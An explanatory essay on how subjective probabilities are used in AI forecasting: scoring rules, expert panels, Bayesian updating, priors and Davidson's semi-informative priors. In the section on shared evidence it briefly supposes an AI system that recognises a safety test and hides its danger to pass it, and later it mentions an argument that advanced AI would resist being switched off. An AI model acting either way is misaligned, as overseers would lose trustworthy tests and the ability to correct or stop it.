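# Explicit Subjective Probabilities in AI Forecasting: Their Use and Limits

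## Explicit probabilities and who uses them to forecast AI

An explicit subjective probability is a number a person gives to show how strongly they believe a claim, such as 10% for something they think unlikely or 90% for something they expect. Philosophers call a belief measured this way a credence, and often write it on a scale from 0 to 1. AI forecasters often use credences for questions ranging from next year's test scores to human extinction, partly because the events have so few precedents that there is little data for ordinary statistics.

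Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, asked a panel of AI experts when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. According to FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 25% chance of this by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034.

A panelist who answers 50% is saying that they would be equally willing to bet for or against a restriction by 2030. They are not claiming that half of all comparable governments restrict such things, or that the outcome is random like a coin toss. A reader can't tell from the number how much thought went into it. One panelist may have reached 50% after a month of reading draft laws, and another because they had no idea. If 2030 passes without a restriction, that alone won't show that 50% was a bad answer. The "median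 expert" is the midpoint of a group whose members disagreed, rather than a particular person.

### Credence, frequency and chance

"Probability" has other meanings, and confusing them causes a good deal of trouble. It can mean a frequency. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt worked out from parish death records that roughly 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday, and anyone with the same records could repeat the calculation. Probability can also mean a physical chance. A radioactive atom has a one-half chance of decaying within its half-life, whatever anyone believes about it and even if it is the only such atom in the laboratory.

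A credence is a person's degree of confidence. It can be based on the other two kinds of probability. For example, someone who knows nothing about a London child except Graunt's figure would sensibly be 36% confident that the child will die young. A government's first restriction on an AI release has no past cases or known physical rate to estimate from, so a credence about it has to rest on judgement. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, a critical essay that uses Graunt as its model of good practice, objects that television audiences hear a researcher's credence about extinction and mistake it for an estimate like Graunt's, based on records. That description of audiences seems right, whether or not the rest of the essay's argument is.

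### Priors, reference classes and resolution

On 12 June 2026, two days after the FRI survey ended, the US government ordered Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models closed to foreign nationals. For a panelist who then heard the news, the earlier 50% was a prior, the credence held before taking new evidence into account. Bayes' rule is the formula for revising the prior in light of that evidence.

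The order closely resembled the event in the question, but the Forecasting Research Institute left the question open because it concerned a restriction on the initial release, and both models were already public. Settling a question under criteria written in advance is called resolution, and this near miss shows why forecasters are careful about the wording. If someone had predicted only that "governments will soon crack down on AI", they and a sceptic could have disagreed about whether the order proved the prediction right.

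One common way to arrive at a probability like the panelists' 50% is to pick a reference class, which is a set of past cases, and start from the base rate, which is how often the event happened in those cases. But an AI release belongs to many reference classes. Regulators routinely hold new drugs back before sale and almost never hold back new software, so a forecaster who compares AI models to drugs will start from a much higher probability than one who compares them to apps.

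Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. For example, about 70% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70% will occur. Calibration describes a long record of forecasts rather than any single one. A well-calibrated forecaster can still be unhelpful. Someone who says "30%" every morning in a town where it rains on 30% of days is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

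### How to score a forecast

Scoring rules grade calibration and informativeness together. The best known is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, write *p* for the stated probability and let *o* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

A lower Brier score is better. Someone who gave a 40% probability to an event that then happened scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. Some authors add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles the score to 0.72, so scores from two papers can be compared directly only if both use the same form.

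The logarithmic score depends on the probability the forecaster gave to whatever actually occurred:

Logarithmic score = ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

The same 40% forecast scores ln(0.4), about −0.92, where higher is better and zero is perfect. The table shows this score with the sign reversed so that lower is better throughout.

| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, it doesn't | Log penalty, event happens | Log penalty, it doesn't |
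|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.010 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.000001 | 6.91 | 0.001 |

The two rules diverge at extreme probabilities. Under the Brier score, a person who said 0.1% and saw the event happen does barely worse than one who said 1%. The logarithmic penalty keeps growing as the forecast approaches 0%, and is infinite for anyone who said 0% and was wrong. But the columns for events that don't happen show little difference between 1% and 0.1% under either rule. If none of fifty unlikely events happened, the scores would hardly separate a forecaster who always said 1% from one who always said 0.1%, though their estimates of the risk differ tenfold. This makes it hard to use scores to find out who is right about rare catastrophes.

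Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. Suppose a person's credence is *q* and they state *p*. By their own lights, their expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

They can't change the last term. The first term reaches its minimum, zero, when *p* = *q*. With a credence of 40%, stating 40% gives an expected score of 0.24, stating 50% gives 0.25, and stating 0% gives 0.40.

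This isn't true of every sensible-looking rule. Suppose the organisers set the penalty to the plain distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring it. The same person would then expect a penalty of 0.4 + 0.2*p*, and would do best to announce 0% for something they think is 40% likely. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, point out that even under a proper rule, a large prize for the top few forecasters can tempt people to exaggerate, since a bold forecast that turns out right beats the cautious ones.

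### Where the practice came from

The theory of subjective probability is about a century old. In a 1926 essay, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring a belief by the odds at which its holder would bet. In the 1930s, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti argued that anyone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. In 1954, the American statistician Leonard Savage showed that a person whose choices obey certain axioms acts as if they had one set of probabilities and one set of values, and chose the option with the highest expected value. These conditions only require consistency, so a person could meet all of them and still be badly wrong about the world.

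Evidence on whether people could do this well came much later, much of it from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. As *Asking Better Questions* (2023) recounts, Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered a four-year forecasting competition that began in 2011 under IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Their team of online volunteers, the Good Judgment Project, won. The questions covered topics such as clashes in the East China Sea and changes of leader in Russia and Zimbabwe. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), the project's best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50/50 in 86.2% of daily forecasts. Tetlock and Mellers called the most accurate 2% of their volunteers superforecasters and had them work in teams.

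Two overlapping online communities had also taken up explicit probabilities. Writers in the rationalist movement, much of it on the forum LessWrong, considered stating credences as numbers a good habit of thought. Effective altruists, who try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, wanted probabilities they could multiply by the stakes to compare AI risk with malaria or factory farming. "P(doom)", the informal name for a person's credence that AI will cause extinction or something comparable, began as an inside joke among rationalists in the late 2000s, according to the Cosmos Institute, and reached the news in 2023 after researchers signed an open letter about the dangers of AI.

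### Who forecasts AI this way now

Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit probabilities on public questions and see the combined forecast. Prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket get their probabilities from trading. If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens sells for 30 cents, people read the price as a 30% chance, though it also reflects fees and who has money to bet. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that these markets went "from an obscure hobby to a multi-billion dollar industry" in 2026. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), he complains that both kinds of site cover few questions and that trickery over resolution criteria is a constant problem.

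Staff at the AI Futures Project, the small nonprofit behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, build quantitative models of when AI will automate coding and research. They then adjust the models' output by judgement and publish the numbers they endorse as all-things-considered forecasts.

AI systems now produce forecasts as well. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports a contest on Metaculus in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots, though not by a statistically significant margin. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the institute's dashboard, on which several leading language models give probabilities for catastrophes.

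### Milestones, dates and catastrophes

Forecasts about AI get lumped together in conversation, but how far anyone can check them depends heavily on the kind of question.

Forecasts of near-term milestones are the easiest to check, some of them within months. For example, FRI asked forecasters for the highest score any AI model would reach on FrontierMath by the start of 2026, 2028 and 2031. FrontierMath is a set of unpublished problems that take expert mathematicians hours or days to solve. The research group Epoch AI reports the scores, and the question's resolution criteria cover what happens if it stops reporting them or if a model turns out to have trained on the problems.

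Dates for general AI are harder to forecast because forecasters must first agree on what counts as general AI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, compare several forecasting targets. "High-level machine intelligence" means machines that outperform humans at every task. "Full automation of labor" also requires that businesses deploy them, and the median dates for the two were decades apart within a single survey. Other forecasters use an economic threshold, such as a year in which world output exceeds 115% of its previous peak. To avoid defining artificial general intelligence, one FRI question asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that it exists.

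People usually quote P(doom), their probability of an AI catastrophe, without defining the catastrophe or giving a date, so two people who quote the same figure may be talking about different events. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that published definitions of AI risk ranged from people finding AI annoying to human extinction. Careful wording can fix this ambiguity, but it can't give forecasters feedback, because the dates are often decades away and nobody would be left to score the forecasts after an extinction. Karger adds that most research on how to forecast well comes from questions whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%, far from the small probabilities at issue here.

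### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. Karger and Tetlock had applied for funding the previous summer, when many people were quoting the table of personal estimates of the risks to humanity in Toby Ord's recent book *The Precipice*. They wanted to know whether other people would give similar estimates, whether people who disagreed could persuade each other, and whether accuracy on short-range questions was associated with particular views on long-range ones.

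The tournament had 169 participants, most likely 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar, writing with FRI, and the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* both report 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but Hadshar's table counts 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so there must have been more than 80. The experts came from several fields, and only about 30 specialized in AI, so the tournament had few experts on extinction caused by AI. FRI also surveyed members of the public for comparison.

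Participants went through four stages:

1. Each person forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and revised their forecasts.
3. FRI merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other, and asked for another revision.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and updated a last time.

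Participants also explained their reasoning at every stage, writing more than five million words in total. Everyone answered the existential risk questions, which covered 2030, 2050 and 2100, and a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions. "Catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant a population below 5,000. Because its funders worried about spreading dangerous ideas, FRI kept questions on engineered and natural pathogens out of the main tournament and asked them in a survey afterwards.

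It is difficult to pay people for accuracy about 2100, so FRI used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and closer predictions earned better scores. This encourages effort, but it rewards accuracy about the world only to the extent that the other participants' forecasts are accurate. Hadshar notes some evidence that people who do well at reciprocal scoring also do well on short-range questions, but no conclusive evidence for long-range ones. FRI also offered prizes for well-argued explanations.

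Karger concedes a flaw in the tournament's design. It had so many questions that too few people gave both an early and a late forecast on the short-range ones to show whether opinions on them converged. Other researchers have still relied on the tournament. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), Matt Clancy treats its forecasts as the "gold standard" for the future risk of biological catastrophe, but warns that they may be wrong. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues published the peer-reviewed account of the tournament in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025).

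### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The XPT collected forecasts from one group of people over a single extended period in 2022. FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025, surveys the same people about once a month and is due to run for at least three years. Murphy and colleagues report that 339 experts answered at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

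The experts who agreed to join differed somewhat from the invited pool as a whole. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of the pool but 28% of respondents, and staff of the top AI companies made up 18% of the pool but 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues weight the answers to correct for this and find that the overall results change little, though weighting can only correct for traits they recorded.

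Each survey has five or six questions. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, superforecasters $1,000 and members of the public $8 a survey, with further prizes for accuracy. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey, and the median superforecaster spends 90 minutes.

For yes-or-no events, panelists give a probability, and FRI applies the Brier score. For quantities, such as the share of work hours in which people use AI, they usually give three values, which they think the truth has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. FRI scores these with a penalty that treats high and low guesses differently. In the usual form of the rule, the penalty on the lowest value is 7.5 for guessing 10 points too high and 2.5 for guessing 10 too low, so panelists minimize their expected penalty by stating the 25% point they actually believe. Where no outside data will exist, FRI plans to ask the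 panel on the due date for its best estimate of the true value.

Some questions still caused confusion. FRI discarded one about AI in schools because panelists had read it in opposite ways. For another, panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three descriptions of AI progress as the best match for reality. An answer of 30% is a predicted share of votes, and the person giving it could be nearly certain or very unsure which description will match best. The white paper's summary originally presented the averages as the probability of each scenario, but FRI later corrected the wording.

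A panel is meant to question the same people repeatedly, and this one has only just begun to repeat its questions. The eighth survey, published in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), was the first to reuse a question from the opening round.

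## What Bayes' rule does with a starting belief

Someone who answers the same forecasting question twice, a year apart, has usually seen new evidence in between. Bayes' rule, which fixes how far that evidence should move them, is simplest in terms of odds: the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and a credence of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. The rule is then a single multiplication:

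Odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is if the claim is true as if it is false. Suppose Ann gives 1% to the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe this century, and Ben gives it 50%. They then learn of a serious incident at an AI company, and they agree that such an incident is ten times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Ann's odds go from 1:99 to 10:99, a credence of about 9%. Ben's go from 1:1 to 10:1, or about 91%.

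Counting possible futures shows why multiplying is right. Ann's credence can be represented as 10,000 possible futures, 100 with a catastrophe and 9,900 without. If the incident happens in half of the catastrophic futures and 5% of the others, she would hear this news in 50 catastrophic futures and 495 safe ones. She discards the rest, and 50 out of 545 is about 9%. Philosophers call this conditionalization. It 
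removes every possibility that the evidence rules out and scales up the probabilities of those that remain until they add up to 100%.

Both have reasoned correctly, and they agree about what happened and how much it matters, but they still end up 82 percentage points apart. The table shows what happens if more incidents of the same strength follow. The incidents must be independent of each other, so two news stories about one incident count once.

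| Incidents so far | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50% |
| 1 | 9% | 91% |
| 2 | 50% | 99% |
| 3 | 91% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 99% | 99.99% |

After each incident, Ann's credence is about what Ben's was two incidents earlier. If she had started at exactly 0%, she would have stayed there, because zero times anything is zero. So some Bayesians think nobody should give 0% to anything that is logically possible. The rule also implies that Ann's possible updates, weighted by how likely she thinks they are, should average to zero. If she thinks her credence will very likely fall a little, she must also see a small chance that it will rise by more.

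### Why credences should be coherent

Bayes' rule assumes that Ann's credences obey the laws of probability. Her credences in a claim and in its negation, for instance, have to add up to 100%. The best-known defence of this requirement is the betting argument that de Finetti and Ramsey began, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives a worked case. Someone is 75% confident of a claim and 30% confident that it is false. If credences are fair betting prices, they'll pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so they spend $105 to get $100 back and lose $5 whatever happens.

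A set of bets like this is called a Dutch book. Someone whose two credences add up to less than 100% also loses money for certain, because they would sell both tickets for less than the $100 they will owe. Later philosophers, including David Lewis and Paul Teller, extended the argument from credences at one time to changes in credence to defend conditionalization.

One standard complaint is that a person who hates gambling might refuse every bet, however confident they are, so credences can differ from betting prices. Another is that losing money seems like the wrong sort of fault, because if believing 75% and 30% is a mistake, it ought to be a mistake even when nobody is taking bets.

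In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce offered an argument that needs no bets. Treat a credence as an estimate of the truth, where truth is 1 and falsehood is 0, and measure its inaccuracy with something like the Brier score. The person with 75% and 30% could have held 72.5% and 27.5% instead. Adding the squared errors for the claim and its negation gives:

| Credences | Total error if the claim is true | Total error if it is false |
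|---|---|---|
| 75% and 30% | 0.15250 | 1.05250 |
| 72.5% and 27.5% | 0.15125 | 1.05125 |

The second pair is closer to the truth either way. The improvement is tiny, but it requires no further knowledge of the world. Such an improvement is always possible for credences that break the laws of probability, and never for credences that obey them.

These are good arguments, but only for consistency. Ann's 1% (with 99% against) passes both tests, as does Ben's 50%, and 99.99% would too. Ben would gladly pay $25 for a ticket that pays $100 if catastrophe occurs, and Ann would gladly sell it to him. One of them will lose money, but nobody can say in advance which, so neither has fallen for a Dutch book.

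### The problem of the priors

Philosophers call the question of which of the many consistent starting points a person should have the problem of the priors. Suppose a naturalist sees a hundred ravens, all of them black. The laws of probability and Bayes' rule together don't require the naturalist to become more confident that the next raven will be black. If the naturalist started with a strange enough prior, one that favours worlds where a long run of black ravens ends in a white one, Bayes' rule would lead the naturalist to expect a white raven next.

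Subjective Bayesians accept this and hold that any coherent prior is permissible, though people may find some of them silly. Objective Bayesians want a further rule to exclude bias, usually the principle of indifference, under which people spread their credence evenly over the possibilities when they have no reason to favour any of them. For an unfamiliar six-sided die, this gives one-sixth for each face, which seems right.

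However, what counts as "evenly" depends on how one divides up the possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a square whose side is between 1 and 4 centimetres long. Spreading credence evenly over lengths gives a probability of one-third that the side is less than 2 centimetres. But the same square has an area between 1 and 16 square centimetres, and a side below 2 means an area below 4, so spreading credence evenly over areas gives 3/15, or one-fifth. A method due to Harold Jeffreys and Edwin Jaynes, which looks for an answer that doesn't depend on the choice of units, gives one-half because it treats each doubling of the side, from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 4, as equally probable.

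An AI forecaster who claims to know nothing about when general AI will arrive could spread their credence evenly over years or over doublings in computing power. When computing power is growing quickly, these two starting beliefs give quite different forecasts for the next decade.

### Whether shared evidence washes the prior out

Subjective Bayesians reply that shared evidence can bring people with different priors close to agreement. In the table of incidents, Ann and Ben began 49 percentage points apart and finished within one point of each other after four incidents. If enough shared evidence always does this, starting beliefs hardly matter, and science can be objective without anyone having to say which prior is correct.

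David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem of this kind in 1962. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) states it for two people who watch the same sequence of observations and update by Bayes' rule. Take every future event *D*, compare the two people's probabilities for it, and call the largest difference the distance between them:

distance = largest value over all *D* of |P₁(*D*) − P₂(*D*)|

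If the two people initially agreed on which events have probability zero, this distance shrinks towards zero as the observations continue. Their probabilities for all future events therefore converge, however far apart they started.

The condition about zeros is stricter than it looks. Suppose Ann is certain that a coin lands heads 50% of the time, while Ben is certain that it lands heads 60% of the time. Both consider every finite string of heads and tails possible, but the theorem concerns the endless sequence, and Ann gives probability zero to the share of heads settling at 60% in the long run. Even after they watch a million tosses together, Ann will still predict 50% for the next one and Ben 60%. If each had allowed even a 1% chance that the other was right about the coin, they would have ended up agreeing. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that the condition is essentially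 necessary.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises three more concerns. The proof needs a rule for adding up infinitely many probabilities that de Finetti himself rejected. The theorem sets no limit on how long agreement will take, so it may come too late to be useful. Strictly, the theorem shows only that the two people must be *certain* they will come to agree, which is a fact about their credences and does not quite guarantee that they will.

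That certainty can itself look unreasonable. *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision* (Weatherson 2016) discusses Gordon Belot's result about a Bayesian who is trying to learn whether an endless string of 0s and 1s eventually repeats. The Bayesian is open-minded if, after any finite stretch, further digits could still push their credence above or below 50%. Belot proved that an open-minded Bayesian must begin 100% confident that their credence will end up on the correct side of 50% and stay there. Yet in one standard mathematical sense, they succeed on only a very small part of all the possible strings. Weatherson takes this as a reason to represent beliefs by sets of probabilities instead of single ones. At the least, the result means that a Bayesian's own confidence in eventually getting to the truth is weak evidence that they will.

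Still, convergence works well enough in ordinary life. Two insurers who disagree about how often a new type of car crashes will agree closely after a few years of claims. AI catastrophe is mostly unlike car crashes in this respect.

Little evidence about the risk of a catastrophe arrives before one happens. Suppose one view is that AI carries a 2% chance of catastrophe every year, and the other is that it carries no such risk. A year without a catastrophe is 98% probable on the first view and certain on the second, so its likelihood ratio is 0.98. Ten such years would lower Ben's probability for the first view from 50% to 45%, and Ann's from 1% to 0.8%. It would take 114 such years to count as strongly against the risk as the single incident counted for it. Only a catastrophe would settle the question quickly, and by then the forecasts would be of no use.

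People also disagree about the likelihood ratios of other evidence, such as safety tests and minor accidents. With a coin, each hypothesis specifies the probability of heads, so everyone has to use the same numbers. No comparable calculation exists for the behaviour of an AI system. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, attribute the uncertainty about AI partly to a lack of historical data and partly to limited understanding of the systems' inner workings. They add that observing a model in the laboratory is unlikely to make anyone certain how it will behave elsewhere.

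Suppose two researchers both start at 10% that a certain AI system is dangerous, and it then passes a demanding safety test. The first thinks a dangerous system would pass only a fifth as often as a safe one, and drops to 2%. The second suspects that the system recognised the test, thinks a dangerous system that is hiding something is twice as likely as a safe one to produce such a spotless result, and rises to 18%. Their estimates diverged even though they started with the same prior and saw the same evidence. Ten more passes on tests of the same kind would widen the gap, unless one researcher changed their mind about what the tests measure.

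Much of what AI forecasters exchange is argument rather than observation, and Bayes' rule in its standard form is hard to apply to arguments. The usual example is Einstein in 1915. Astronomers had known for over fifty years that Mercury's orbit drifted in a way Newton's theory couldn't explain. Einstein worked out that general relativity implied the drift, and he became more confident in the theory. He was surely right to, but he had only discovered a logical consequence, not observed anything new, and the laws of probability require people to be certain of logical truths from the start. Philosophers have tried treating "the theory implies the drift" as a fact one can learn, but this is hard to reconcile with the requirement of certainty. A forecaster who reads a persuasive argument that advanced AI would resist being switched off is in the same position as Einstein. The argument may well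 justify a change in their belief, but the convergence theorem doesn't establish how large that change should be, or whether other readers will change their beliefs in the same way.

For near-term AI milestones, results arrive every few months, so the evidence may outweigh the prior. For a one-off catastrophe, the prior is likely to determine much of the final probability.

### Laplace's rule of succession

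If the prior matters that much, it would help to calculate it rather than guess. The oldest method for events that have never happened comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far.

For general AI the reasoning goes as follows. Treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance *p* of success. Knowing nothing about *p*, start by spreading credence evenly over every value from 0 to 1. Laplace showed that after *n* failures in a row, the chance that the next trial also fails is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). It is as if one had seen two extra trials before the start, one success and one failure. To get through *m* more years without success, all of them have to fail:

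(*n*+1)/(*n*+2) × (*n*+2)/(*n*+3) × … × (*n*+*m*)/(*n*+*m*+1) = (*n*+1)/(*n*+*m*+1)

Nearly everything cancels, and the chance of at least one success is whatever is left over:

P(success within *m* years) = *m*/(*n*+*m*+1)

AI research is usually said to have begun at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Counting from then to 2026 gives *n* = 70, and the chance of general AI within ten years is 10/81, or 12%. But someone might reasonably object that the early decades were hopeless because researchers lacked computing power, and that the serious attempt began in 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest and started the current boom. Then *n* = 14, and the chance rises to 10/25, or 40%.

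The forecaster has to choose the date, because the formula can't determine which one is right. Choosing 2012 is a substantial judgement about which AI research counts, and it more than triples the forecast. The judgement is easy to miss because the calculation looks neutral.

The rule has two worse problems. First, it gives implausibly high chances of early success. Before any failures, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year, so the Dartmouth researchers should have given even odds to finishing by 1957 and 91% to finishing within a decade. Second, the forecast depends on the length of a trial, which should make no difference. If a trial is a month instead of a year, the 91% becomes 99%, and if it is two years, it becomes 83%.

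### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021) makes the fullest attempt to repair the method in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He defines general AI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He then imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956 and is told each year only how much effort and computing power went into AI and whether anyone has built general AI. He asks what probability that person should assign to general AI being built by 2036.

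Davidson's main change is to replace Laplace's 50% for the first year with something believable. If the chance of success in the first year is 1/*N*, and the rest of Laplace's setup stays the same, the formula becomes:

P(success within *m* years) = *m*/(*n*+*m*+*N*−1)

Laplace's rule is the case *N* = 2. With a first-year chance of 1/*N*, there is a 50% chance of success within the first *N* − 1 years. A first-year chance of 1/300 therefore implies a median wait of about three centuries, with wide uncertainty. The table applies the formula to the ten years after 2026.

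| Count from | First-year chance 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 12% | 5.6% | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| 2000 | 27% | 7.4% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 2012 | 40% | 8.1% | 3.1% | 1.0% |

At 1/300 the start date barely matters, because someone who always expected the work to take centuries learns little from a few decades of failure. This is an improvement, but the forecast now depends heavily on *N*, so the forecaster has to make a judgement about *N* instead of the start date.

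Davidson gets *N* from four reference classes, and he is frank that he finds all of the resulting arguments fairly weak:

- **Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build.** He lists 11 successes, with a median time of 75 years, and tries to allow for the failures that nobody puts on such lists. His estimates run from 1/300 to 1/50, with a floor of 1/3,000. He considers this class the most relevant.
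- **High-impact technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020.** If there were about ten and he expects fewer than half of one to arrive per decade, the first-year chance should be below about 1/100.
- **Developments that transformed work and society.** Assuming there have been two in history, and adjusting for the faster pace of modern technology, he gets an upper limit of 1/130.
- **Famous mathematical conjectures.** About 1 in 170 of the open ones fell each year. The data here are the best of the four, and he thinks the class is the least informative, since proving a theorem isn't much like building general AI.

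He chooses a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle. With the count starting in 1956, the middle value gives a probability of about 4% by 2036, as estimated at the end of 2020.

Davidson then changes what counts as a trial. If a trial is a 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, the central figure rises to 8%, because the field has been growing faster than research in general. If a trial is a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system, the figure is 15%, because budgets were rising and computing was getting cheaper, so many trials would occur before 2036. He averages over these versions, gives some weight to general AI being impossible, and lowers the weight of any version that had given a high probability of success by 2020.

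| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year chance | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on trials as years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on trials as researcher effort | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on trials as computing power | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on "impossible" | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| General AI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| General AI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The high case also relies mostly on a late start date. Davidson says he set the weights by intuition and that other people using the framework would get different results. His high estimate for 2036 is still 18 times his low one.

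The most heated objection is to the assumption that every trial has the same chance of success. In the LessWrong comments on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, an explainer of the report, one reader denied that this was "anything like a remotely sane model" of invention. The reader argued that early attempts at an invention have essentially no chance, and that success becomes almost inevitable once the prerequisites are in place. Another commenter replied that Edison tried thousands of materials for a light-bulb filament without noticeable progress until one worked. The critic responded that Edison's work came at the end of a much longer history, and that the ancient Greeks could have tried for centuries without producing a bulb.

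The critic seems right about the history, but Davidson argues that it makes less difference than one would think. He tried models in which researchers have to complete several steps in order, which makes early success very improbable. After a few decades, these models' yearly chances of success came within a factor of two of the simple model's, as long as he kept the same overall chance of success in the first century. This happens because his isolated observer doesn't know how many steps remain, and for all they know there is only one. Someone who thinks they can see how many steps remain would be right to reject that starting point.

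This leads to a more serious limitation, which Davidson lists himself. The framework leaves out how close AI systems are to general AI and how quickly they are improving, which many people consider the most important evidence. He calculated that if general AI hadn't arrived by the end of 2025, his central figure for 2036 should fall from 8% to 4.6%. The calculation treats five years of very rapid progress only as five more years of failure. That is legitimate for a prior, which is supposed to come before the other evidence, but it would be a mistake to quote 4.6% as a forecast.

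It's also hard for a forecaster in 2021 to forget that nobody had built general AI. In a comment under *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, the forum post that announced the work, Davidson conceded to a defender of Laplace's rule that this knowledge might have influenced his choice of first-year chances. If so, he has counted the failure twice, once in choosing *N* and again in the formula, and his numbers are too low. But he also gave a good reason not to simply use Laplace's rule. If someone in 1956 gave 20% to general AI being impossible and 80% to Laplace's rule, then by 2020 they should be more than 90% sure that it is impossible, because the rule assigns such a high probability to early success. That leaves less than a 2% chance of general AI by 2036. Replacing Laplace's 50% first-year chance with 1/100 raises this to 6%, because the years of failure are then weaker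 evidence that general AI is impossible.

Epoch AI's original explainer, *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), concludes that the choice of reference classes greatly affects the result. Some critics of AI risk estimates go further and deny that any reference class fits an AI catastrophe. Davidson's report doesn't address their objection, since it is about when general AI might arrive, and a date alone doesn't show whether the result would be a disaster.

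In Davidson's framework, AI researchers' failures since the 1950s are not enough to show that success must be a long way off, though people often cite them as if they were. To put the chance of success by 2036 at only about 1%, a sceptic would need to have started with a first-year chance of around 1/1,000, which means expecting in 1956 that the work would probably take about a thousand years. That may have been a sensible expectation, but it is a belief about how hard the problem is, and sixty-odd years of failure added very little to it.

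### Intuition as evidence

Davidson came to distrust priors that appeal to simplicity or symmetry, and thought people should base theirs on reference classes where they can. A subjective Bayesian would say that Davidson had to use intuition to choose and weigh the classes, and that there's nothing embarrassing about this. Skillful Reasoning's *The Problem of the Priors*, a textbook chapter, suggests that common-sense intuitions may be inescapable in all reasoning that falls short of deductive proof. Scientists rely on such intuitions when they prefer a simple explanation to a complicated one. On this view, Bayes' rule is like logic, which people can use to work out what follows from their premises, though they have to find the premises elsewhere.

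An intuition can also be evidence if experience has trained it. For example, a veteran engineer might get a bad feeling about some projects. If she had that feeling about 80% of the projects that later ran late and only 20% of those that finished on time, it has a likelihood ratio of 4. If 30% of projects run late in general, her colleagues should raise their estimate to 63% when she has a bad feeling about a plan, even if she can't tell them what is wrong with it. But if they already used her experience to arrive at the 30%, they have to avoid counting it again.

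The engineer's frown changes the odds by a factor of 4 because she has seen how hundreds of projects turned out. An AI researcher may have comparable experience predicting whether the next model will beat a given test, but nobody has such experience with AI catastrophes. A researcher's hunch about extinction may still reflect real knowledge of how AI systems behave, but we have no record to show how much, if at all, it should change anyone else's estimate.

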